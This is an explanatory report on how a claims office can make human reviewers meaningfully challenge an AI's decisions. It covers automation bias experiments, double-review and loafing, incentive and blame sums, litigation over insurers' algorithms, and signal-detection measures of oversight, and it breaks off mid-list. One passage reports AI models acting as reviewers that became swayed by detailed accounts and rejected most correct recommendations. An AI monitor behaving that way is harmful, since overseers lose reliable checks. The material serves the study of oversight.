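*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* tested whether practising with a computer simulation would help 52 student respiratory therapists at two Canadian schools speak up. All of them had classroom teaching on speaking up, and about half also used the simulation. In a later exercise, they watched a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube while the patient's condition worsened. A student counted as speaking up only after three direct challenges. Of the students who had used the simulation, 18 of 23 spoke up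 (78%), compared with 19 of 27 who had not used it (70%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a different simulation about six months after the computer practice, 56% of each group spoke up. Of the 25 returning students who had spoken up the first time, nine did not speak up the second time. Only three of the 34 students who took part used any CUS phrases.

How often students spoke up differed far more between the two schools than between the two groups. In the first simulation, 19 of 20 students spoke up at one school and 18 of 30 at the other. Staff at the first school mentioned an instructor who had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of the programme. This is weak evidence, because the researchers learned of the instructor only when they looked for an explanation afterwards, but it suggests that a claims office might gain more from a respected colleague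 who regularly invites disagreement than from another course.

Some students kept quiet because they had not noticed the doctor's breaches. In the second simulation, a doctor threw a sterile line into a bin, took it out and went on using it. Some students looked straight at the doctor during such breaches and later insisted they had not seen them, although nearly all understood why the doctor's actions were wrong. Assertiveness training would not have helped these students, and it won't help a claims reviewer who never opens page 12.

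Training can also change attitudes without changing behaviour. In a study by O'Connor and colleagues, described by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, interns watched videos of senior doctors discussing times when they had struggled to be assertive. Afterwards, the interns felt more positive about speaking up to seniors, but their behaviour in practice exercises did not significantly improve. *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) reports a similar result among 22 trainees on a week-long simulation course. The half who had an extra lesson on speaking up had a more assertive attitude at follow-up, but they did not improve significantly more at speaking up than the others. Both groups improved over four simulations, perhaps through practice or because they got used to the simulator.

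Other evidence is more encouraging but doesn't show that patients benefited. PSNet, a US patient safety site, summarises a review that found assertiveness training effective for nurses and medical trainees, though none of the studies reviewed examined clinical outcomes. After a long programme that combined several kinds of training, staff scored 5.9 on a questionnaire about speaking up, compared with 5.2 for a benchmark group (Walther, 2022). The scores are self-reported, and the two groups may have differed before the programme began.

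*Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that this research puts too much responsibility on junior staff and neglects how leaders sustain silence. In one study in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review, nurses watched a video in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses then drew up action plans, and their scores on a speaking-up survey rose. In another study in the review, teams felt less safe when the person leading a discussion of their work made negative judgements. A claims supervisor could apply this by thanking a reviewer who challenges a decision and asking about the evidence before judging whether the reviewer is right.

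### Whether two people catch more than one

An office may require a second signature to guard against silent or careless reviewers. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. 144 students used a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

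When the automated aid failed to announce an event, pairs missed it as often as individuals did, and they followed the aid's wrong instructions just as often. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so pairs did not have twice the attention of one person. Across all conditions, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither ordering them to verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Training that explained automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but it didn't help participants notice events the aid had missed.

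Adding a second person may also reduce the first person's effort. Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard on a shared task than when working alone. Requiring a second signature encourages it because each person can expect the other to catch what they miss, and nobody may be able to tell afterwards who was careless. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on this problem, in which people checked an automated system alone or with a partner.

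*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments in which people checked less when they had a partner. In one experiment, a pair together checked about as many of the system's decisions as one person working alone. In another, the effect was smaller when partners were told that they would each receive feedback on their own checking. This is a reason to record each reviewer's answer separately instead of putting two names under one decision.

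### Blind and visible second reviews

Partners in these experiments worked at the same time, whereas in a claims office one reviewer would usually follow another. A second review is blind if the second reviewer can't see the first reviewer's decision, and visible if they can.

Cymek tested blind and visible checking by pairs, using images designed to resemble mammograms. Each experiment had about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs. In the blind experiment, team members searched longer than people working alone and found more targets, but they also raised more false alarms. In the visible experiment, the second inspectors saw the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

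A visible second review may therefore help to check a challenge, since the second reviewer can go straight to the document the first one cited. A blind review seems safer for finding errors the first reviewer missed. This division of work is only an inference from image searches, but other experiments Cymek describes also favour blind review. When people checked the quality of chemicals, those who saw a reliable partner's ratings greatly reduced their own checking, while those who worked blind did not.

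The evidence from medicine is less clear. In some studies, adding a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers detected on mammograms, while others found no gain or too many false alarms. In one comparison, second readers who couldn't see the first reader's result detected marginally more cancers than those who could, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. In interviews about double-checking drug doses, hospital staff described feeling less responsible, skipping the check when busy and deferring to authority.

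In theory, adding a second reviewer catches many more errors. If each person independently catches a share c of the errors, two people together catch 1 − (1 − c)². Two inspectors who each catch 70% would together catch 91%. The table applies the formula to the 400 monthly errors in the claims office, assuming that either reviewer can stop a decision by challenging it.

| Arrangement | Each reviewer's catch rate | Errors caught |
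|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25% | 100 |
| Two reviewers, no loss of effort | 25% | 175 |
| Two reviewers, some loafing | 20% | 144 |
| Two reviewers, more loafing | 13.4% | 100 |

In the last row, the office pays for a second reviewer and gains nothing. Even without loafing, a second 5-minute review of every claim takes 833 hours a month and saves only 750 hours, assuming each error caught saves ten. It would also raise the number of correct AI decisions that reviewers challenge from 480 to 936. On the 1,000 claims where the AI's confidence is lowest, a second review takes 83 hours and catches about 37 more errors, which saves roughly 370 hours.

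In practice, reviewers are not fully independent, because a scan that one person can't read will probably be unreadable to another too. Two claims reviewers who have both seen the AI's answer are also both influenced by it, so they may agree only because each followed the AI. The second reviewer should therefore record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision.

The first human reviewer is the second checker, after the AI. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked the document, but not when the first checker was less reliable. An AI that is right 96% of the time resembles the highly reliable checker. A reviewer may also treat a later appeal as another check, although many applicants never appeal.

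### Who may overrule the AI

Reviewers need to know what they may do without asking permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes two relevant principles of oversight, that reviewers know they may override the system and that doing so does not harm their careers. Pay and targets can undermine this career protection even where the formal rules support it.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) show in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that a review job can be confusing when nobody defines it. They asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves, then realised they couldn't finish in time. The participants disagreed about what they were responsible for. One felt bad about lowering marks that the AI had set too high, because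 the students would otherwise have kept the points. Another felt safer because the AI shared the responsibility, which may also encourage reviewers to make less effort.

When participants designed their own screens, two groups left out the accept button for individual tests so that reviewers would not feel obliged to regrade each one. This could work for staff who monitor patterns across many claims, but it wouldn't suit the claims office's main queue, where the law may require a person to consider each decision.

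Different people can have different powers over an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that evaluates applicants and may do worse when its software transcribes them badly. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. Staff who monitor the whole system can stop the evaluation software and warn the others. Compliance staff can also stop it and suggest how to fix unfair results.

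The claims office could let any reviewer override a refusal without permission if they cite a document that contradicts it. A reviewer with a doubt but no document should be able to pause the decision and refer it to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody oversee an AI's output if they benefit from its approval. A manager whose project depends on the AI's success should therefore not be the only person who can uphold a challenge.

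### Who answers a challenge, and how soon

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is only a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. It describes escalation paths with triggers, named parties and response times. The table shows one way the claims office could set these, which has not been tested.

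| What the reviewer has found | Who decides | Answer due | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document that contradicts a refusal | The reviewer | Immediately | No wait |
| A doubt that the file can't settle | A named senior colleague or their deputy | Next working day | The office holds the decision |
| A supervisor's reply that ignores the cited document | A named person outside the team | Two working days | The office holds the decision |
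| The same fault in several files | The person who maintains the model | Two working days | A supervisor may send all such claims to people |

A missed deadline should never count as approval. The claim should go to the deputy instead, because a sick applicant may be waiting for money. If a fifth of the office's 580 monthly challenges each take 20 minutes of a senior colleague's time, answering them will take about 39 hours a month. Unless the office sets this time aside, the answers will come late and reviewers may stop asking.

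The office also has to accept that a challenge can have negative consequences. *LAAF* notes that oversight depends on an institution's willingness to bear the consequences of an override, and that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms were done under simulated conditions. An office can test its willingness by checking what happened the last time a reviewer held up an urgent decision and turned out to be wrong.

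### Telling reviewers what happened

Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to contribute something meaningful, and many added progress bars to their designs. The researchers suggest also showing reviewers how many AI errors they found and how many students passed because of a correction, but warn that too much feedback could overwhelm people. The workshops recorded what 12 people wanted but did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

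Feedback can also discourage challenges. Claims reviewers challenge 580 decisions each month, and the AI is right about 480 of them, so 83% of honest replies would tell the reviewer that the decision stands. If a reply says only "AI correct", reviewers might stop raising challenges. The reply should explain what settled the question and whether the challenge was reasonable given the evidence in the file. For example, a reviewer was right to ask about a second letter even if it turned out to concern another illness.

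Reviewers should also hear about errors that audits found in claims they had approved, or they will learn only about the cases they already doubted. A regular team discussion could cover both kinds of cases. Some workshop participants wanted to share unusual cases with their peers, and one group designed a board for this. In a claims office, such a board could list the kinds of errors the AI is currently making, without naming the applicant or the reviewer.

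Challenges must also reach the people who maintain the model. If each reviewer corrects a misread date and moves on, the maintainers may never learn that forty others made the same correction. If reviewers record a short code for the fault and a link to the page, software can group matching reports and send them to the maintainers with a deadline. The maintainers should then tell the reviewers whether they have fixed the fault, have not yet fixed it or could not reproduce it.

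The maintainers should be careful about training the model on reviewers' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve explanations just because they are fluent. Training the model on those approvals may teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make its errors even harder to catch. The maintainers should treat a decision as a correct example only if someone has checked it carefully, and the checked decisions should include some that nobody challenged.

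## Pay, targets and blame

A claims reviewer who may override a refusal without permission can still be worse off for doing so. Challenging a decision takes time, which lowers the reviewer's income if the office pays by the claim, or their ranking if it ranks staff by speed. A mistaken challenge may also come up in the reviewer's next appraisal, while there is often no reward for a correct one.

### The reviewer's own sum

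Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, as the reviewer judges it. Let b be the reward for a correct challenge, k the penalty for a mistaken one and t the effort of challenging, all in the same units. The reward and the penalty can include praise and embarrassment as well as money. If accepting the AI's decision costs the reviewer nothing, a challenge pays when

p × b > t + (1 − p) × k,

which is the same as

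p > (t + k) ÷ (b + k).

With b = 10, k = 5 and t = 2, the reviewer needs to be 47% sure that the AI is wrong before challenging it, or 20% sure if there is no penalty for a mistaken challenge.

The office would often want a challenge at a much lower level of doubt than the reviewer would. Suppose a reviewer sees a 15% chance that a refusal is wrong, and an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes. Letting the refusal stand would waste 90 minutes on average, while a senior colleague could settle the doubt in 20. The reviewer still gains by keeping quiet, even without the penalty.

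This rule describes a reviewer who already has a doubt, but most doubts arise only after someone looks for them. By the office's break-even formula, a reviewer who cared only about a reward for each error found would gain from a 5-minute review only if that reward were worth more than 500 minutes of effort. Few offices would pay more than a day's wages per error, so they depend on reviewers who check for other reasons, such as professional pride, concern for applicants or the expectation that someone will ask how they decided.

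### Holding reviewers to account

*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. People make less effort when they share a task with a colleague, and they similarly feel less responsible for a task they share with an automated system. Having to explain their decisions might counteract this.

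Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a simulator experiment, similar to the one with pairs, in which students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions from an automated aid. They did this even though they overestimated how often the aid was wrong, putting it at about 18% of instructions when the true figure was 6%. But they were taking part for course credit, so following a bad instruction probably had little consequence for them.

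Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An office that holds reviewers accountable only for speed should therefore not expect the same benefit.

By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability made no significant difference to how professional pilots handled automation failures. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and these pilots may simply be more careful. Professional pilots also answer for their flying every day, so imposing accountability in an experiment may have added little.

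*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a third pattern, from a simulated combat task in which 52 students had an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid misidentified more targets, except when they were accountable for their performance. Accountability may be most useful when an AI is performing badly, but the experiment was small and even its better aid was far less accurate than the claims office's AI.

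An office can apply these findings with little extra work by asking each reviewer to explain a few randomly chosen decisions a week, including both approvals and challenges.

### Why bonuses work in one experiment and not in another

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested whether a larger bonus makes people check an AI's answers. The 114 online participants solved difficult mazes with an AI's help, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

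Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, which made a wrong answer easier to spot. On the researchers' scale, the highlighting reduced overreliance by more than twice as much as the higher bonus did. In the reviewer's sum, reducing t had a larger effect than multiplying b by 50. However, the highlighting always showed the AI's route accurately, and few real explanations are that faithful. The mazes were also a low-stakes game that some participants enjoyed.

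Jain and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they offered some of their fact-checkers a bonus equal to an hour's pay. Workers earned it if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. On the sentences the AI was least sure about, workers without AI help scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, they scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

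The bonus did not reduce overreliance. Even when both groups could earn it, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than workers without help on the cases the AI got wrong. Paying people to try harder may help if they are accepting the AI's answer to save effort, but it will do less about strong automation bias, in which they have already seen the evidence and still follow the AI.

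The design of the bonus may also have weakened its effect. A worker who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% on six sentences, but only a 16% chance on 14, which is roughly how many sentences workers in these experiments rated in an hour. Such a worker could therefore improve their chance of earning the bonus by rating fewer sentences. Workers with the bonus took longer over each sentence, although they may have been more careful.

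Few other experiments help settle the matter. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Fifty-two of them mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few studies that deliberately varied pay used different tasks and measured different things. One found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. This does not contradict the maze experiment, because people can trust a system and still check it when a mistake costs them money.

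Participants also have to understand a bonus before it can influence them, but only five of the 97 studies discussed how the researchers had explained their bonus scheme. In one, the researchers promised $2 to at least the top half of participants and then paid everyone.

A more basic problem is that laboratory pay is a poor model of a job. Crowd workers take part mainly for money, in sessions often shorter than an hour, and their mistakes don't deprive any applicant of sick pay. Kaur and colleagues note that researchers often use bonuses to imitate the stakes of real decisions without knowing whether this works. A claims reviewer has a salary, a reputation and a supervisor, any of which may matter more than 50 cents. The experiments therefore show that incentives can change reliance on AI better than they predict how much a particular bonus would change it at work.

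### A target tied to the algorithm's prediction

Targets can discourage reviewers from challenging AI decisions even when challenges are allowed. naviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* recounts a report by the health news site STAT that the company had a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

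One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average, 50 patients with 20-day predictions would share ten spare days, and one patient who needed two more weeks would use them all.

A target like this penalises correct challenges as well as mistaken ones. For a challenge to be worthwhile to the reviewer, p must then exceed (t + k) ÷ b. With the earlier values, that threshold is 70% instead of 47%. If the reviewer gains nothing from being right, they have no incentive to challenge, however certain they are.

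The company disputes this account of the tool. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for informing families and care providers about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said staff do not use it to decide coverage, which depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

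Patients and their families sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed most of their claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), these claims depend on whether the insurer honored its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

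The same order, from March 2026, requires the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care, going back to November 2017. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. A stricter coverage policy could have had the same effect, so the increase does not show that staff were afraid to disagree with the algorithm. The pay and discipline records would be better evidence of whether they were.

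The court has not ruled on whether the algorithm replaced doctors' judgment. The companies deny the allegations and any liability in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and argue that the case should not become a class action. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because on 1 September the court extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

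Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responds to a social media post that claimed the AI had a 90% error rate. The figure appears to come from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That is not the AI's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

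### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Speed can have the same effect as a target. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of work. At five minutes each, as in the claims office, it would have taken 25,000 hours. Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot open the patient's file, so they will almost never have a doubt, and the reward for raising one hardly matters.

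Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, does not use AI and helps doctors get paid faster. It also said that the check happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care, although a patient may still receive a bill. The reported speed shows that nobody examined these cases individually, but not how many of the refusals were wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. Both lawsuits concern whether an insurer that promises a doctor's judgment has provided it.

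### Who takes the blame

People may judge a reviewer who follows a wrong AI decision differently from one who overrules a correct decision, though both have made a mistake. Researchers have studied this by asking members of the public to act as jurors in cases about doctors.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce their inclination to hold the doctor liable.

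In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had detected the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same error in both versions. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

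These results suggest that agreeing with an AI offers some protection from blame, which gives a cautious professional another reason to defer. But the participants read short stories on their own, without a trial or a discussion with other jurors, and a claims reviewer is more likely to answer to a supervisor than to a jury. Supervisors too may find it more natural to ask why a reviewer ignored the system than why they followed it.

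Some mistakes are also easier to discover than others. If a reviewer overrides a correct refusal, the office pays money it did not owe, and its accountants may find the payment. The office usually learns that a reviewer upheld a wrong refusal only if the applicant appeals.

An office might try to offset the penalty for mistaken challenges by also penalizing missed errors. Let m be the penalty for accepting a wrong decision and d the share of those decisions that the office later discovers. The reviewer now challenges when p exceeds (t + k) ÷ (b + k + d × m). With a penalty of 20 and 5% of missed errors discovered, the threshold falls only from 47% to 44%. It would fall to 20% if the office discovered every missed error. Removing the penalty for mistaken challenges would also lower it to 20%, without any audits.

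Heavy blame for missed errors also gives reviewers a reason to escalate every awkward claim. Supervisors should judge a decision by what the file showed at the time, preferably before learning how it turned out. When investigating an override, they should also know how often the AI is wrong on that type of claim, since the mock jurors became more lenient once they knew about false alarms.

### How each pay scheme can be gamed

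The table compares five ways to reward or protect reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested them against each other in a working review office.

| Scheme | What it encourages | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per case | Finishing claims | Reviewers approve without opening the file |
| Pay for accuracy on audited cases | Decisions that an auditor would agree with | Reviewers approve everything and avoid difficult claims |
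| Bounty for each error found | Searching for errors | Reviewers challenge too much, or look only for easy errors |
| Protected time | Reading the documents | Managers fill the time with more claims, or reviewers leave files open while doing something else |
| No penalty for reasoned challenges | Raising doubts | Reviewers paste in a stock reason or pass on work they dislike |

Pay per case is the worst choice where errors are hard to see. A reviewer who spends one minute on each claim instead of five earns five times as much, and the errors this lets through may never be found. Pay per case also raises t, because each challenge takes time the reviewer could spend on the next paid claim. If t rises from 2 to 4, the reviewer needs to be 60% sure, instead of 47%, that the AI is wrong before challenging it.

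When AI errors are rare, paying reviewers for accuracy rewards them for approving everything. Suppose the office audits 20 of a reviewer's claims each month and pays a bonus if all 20 decisions are right. A reviewer who accepts every AI decision without reading it would earn the bonus in 44% of months. A reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors and never overrides a correct decision would earn it in 54%. The careful reviewer does much more work for a small advantage, and both will conclude that the bonus is mostly luck.

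One study in the review by Kaur and colleagues paid 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. If there are two possible answers and overriding the AI takes no extra effort, a person paid this way gains by overriding it only when it is more likely wrong than right. Changing the amounts, even to larger sums, does not change this threshold. It is sensible for replacing a decision but far too high for asking a question about one. An office that pays for accuracy should therefore not count a request for evidence as a mistake.

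Bounties reward the search itself, but their size is hard to set. With no penalty and an effort of 2, a bounty of 10 makes a challenge worthwhile once the reviewer is 20% sure the AI is wrong. A bounty of 50 lowers that threshold to 4%, which is the office's error rate, so a reviewer would break even by challenging every claim without reading it. A reviewer who earns a bounty for each misread date also has a reason not to report the fault to the people who maintain the model. Paying the whole team once for the first report of a new type of fault would avoid this, although the team might then argue about what counts as new.

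Protected time reduces the reviewer's effort instead of changing the reward. If the office sets aside paid time for challenges, so that t falls to zero for the reviewer, the threshold drops from 47% to 33%. Removing the penalty for mistaken challenges instead would lower it to 20%. Doing both would make any doubt worth raising, which could overwhelm the senior staff who answer challenges. The office can limit this by protecting only challenges that cite a page or name a missing document, and by checking a few of the reasons each month. A quota for challenges would not be a substitute, since reviewers could fill it with trivial ones.

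For the claims office, the most defensible combination is a fixed salary, protected time and a written rule that a reasoned challenge never counts against a reviewer. The office should use audit results to coach reviewers, not to set their pay, because 20 audited claims contain fewer than one error on average and are too small a sample for that. It also has to check its managers' targets. If a supervisor's bonus depends on how many claims the team closes by Friday, reviewers will soon learn that challenges late in the week are unwelcome, even with the written rule in place.

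## Measuring how often and how well reviewers challenge

A claims office that has given its reviewers protected time and freedom to disagree will want to know whether they now catch more errors. Its software can report the challenge rate immediately, but that rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. Two teams could each review 10,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong, and challenge 300, yet one could catch far more of the errors than the other.

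| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions challenged | 120 | 30 |
| Correct decisions challenged | 180 | 270 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| False challenge rate | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Challenging 300 decisions at random would catch about 12 errors, so team B does better than chance. But team A catches four times as many errors as team B and raises fewer needless objections. To compare the teams this way, the office must know which decisions were wrong, and that requires thorough audits or planted errors.

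### Separating skill from readiness to object

Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to judge human oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each decision arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who challenges it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the levels overlap, so with any threshold the reviewer will miss some errors and challenge some correct decisions.

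Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct decisions arouse. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies. If H is the catch rate and F the false challenge rate, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52 and 1.9% becomes −2.08. Team A's d′ is therefore −0.52 + 2.08, or about 1.6, and team B's is −1.44 + 1.91, or about 0.5. If the theory's assumptions hold, a reviewer from team A who saw one wrong and one correct decision side by side would pick the wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for a reviewer from team B.

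The criterion is zero when a reviewer misses errors at the same rate as they challenge correct decisions, and positive when they need more evidence before objecting. It is 1.3 for team A and 1.7 for team B, so both are reluctant to object. Some reluctance makes sense when 24 out of 25 decisions are correct.

These formulas assume that reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and correct decisions, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test that assumption. They also fail when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The usual correction is to add half a case to each count of challenges and one case to each total.

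A change to the review step can move the threshold without improving sensitivity (d′). Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence than people without AI to report a theme, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly. A screen that helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer did not significantly change the threshold. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to the threshold.

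The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was not necessarily harmful. Participants without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations moved participants closer to a neutral threshold. The experiment measured how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they challenged the AI. But it shows that an office could redesign its screen, find accuracy unchanged, and miss a change in the kind of mistake its reviewers make.

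AI reviewers can shift in the same way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how much detail another model supposedly gave about its own checking. The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a change that a count of caught errors would have missed. The two most advanced models barely changed.

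### What low override rates prove

Governments often require a person to oversee their algorithms, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes this requirement as a centrepiece of efforts to regulate them. When staff almost never override an algorithm, critics suspect rubber-stamping, but its owners can reply that it is nearly always correct. The override rate alone cannot show who is right, just as the share of drug alerts that doctors dismissed did not show how many alerts deserved attention.

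A low override rate limits how many errors overrides can correct. If the AI gets a share e of all decisions wrong and staff override a share r, they correct at most r ÷ e of the errors. If the error rate is 4% and the override rate is 1%, they correct at most a quarter of the errors, even if every override is right.

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, it scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8, and the total determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that a third of unemployed people were put in the third profile, which gave them access to little of the help. Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. If at least one profile in ten was wrong, their changes corrected less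 than a tenth of the errors.

Some of the clerks were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why, and found that policy and organisational factors played a part. It also found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. HIIG similarly describes clerks who adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who changes an answer to get a different profile has disagreed with the algorithm, but the records show no override. A claims office should therefore also count how often reviewers edit a date or category and run the AI again.

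Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system calculates a risk level, and the officer can raise it. Officers reportedly keep the calculated level about 95% of the time. If the level were wrong in 20% of cases, they could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors. If it were wrong in 5%, the same 5% override rate could mean they corrected anywhere from none to all of them.

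Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score before they decide whether to order an investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. Researchers could later identify these errors by comparing the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen. They found that staff were less likely to follow a miscalculated score than a correct one. Staff overrode most of the recommendations based on miscalculated scores, and were particularly good at ordering an investigation when the displayed score was too low.

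"Wrong" here means that the system had miscalculated the score, not that it had misjudged the danger to the child. A correctly calculated score can also be misleading, but the fault could not be used to test whether staff noticed such scores. Still, the comparison shows that people can use an algorithm's scores every day and still reject bad ones. The staff had other information about the family and used it in their decisions.

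### Judges who overrode an algorithm

US judges often see an algorithm's prediction before deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. Their overrides are hard to assess because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. A claims office has a similar problem when applicants don't appeal a wrong refusal.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* develops statistical methods for estimating the quality of overrides despite these missing outcomes. It finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

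The judges may have had a harder task than the staff in Allegheny County. A miscalculated score may clash with a family's record, but the bail algorithm was working as intended, so judges could improve on it only by using information it lacked or by weighing the same facts better. They may also have had aims that the accuracy measure left out. Even so, the result is a strong argument against treating overrides as evidence of good oversight.

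A small office that wants to let only its best reviewers override the AI may struggle to identify them, because luck can make equally skilled reviewers look very different. Suppose ten reviewers share the office's usual 580 challenges a month, and each challenge has the same 17% chance of being right. Reviewers would be right about ten times on average, but in a typical month the most successful would be right about 14 times and the least successful about six, through chance alone. To compare reviewers' skill, the office would need many months of data. It would also have to assign claims at random, or a reviewer who received harder claims would seem less skilled.

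### Correcting oneself and holding firm

If reviewers judge a claim before seeing the AI's answer, the office can measure how they handle disagreement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
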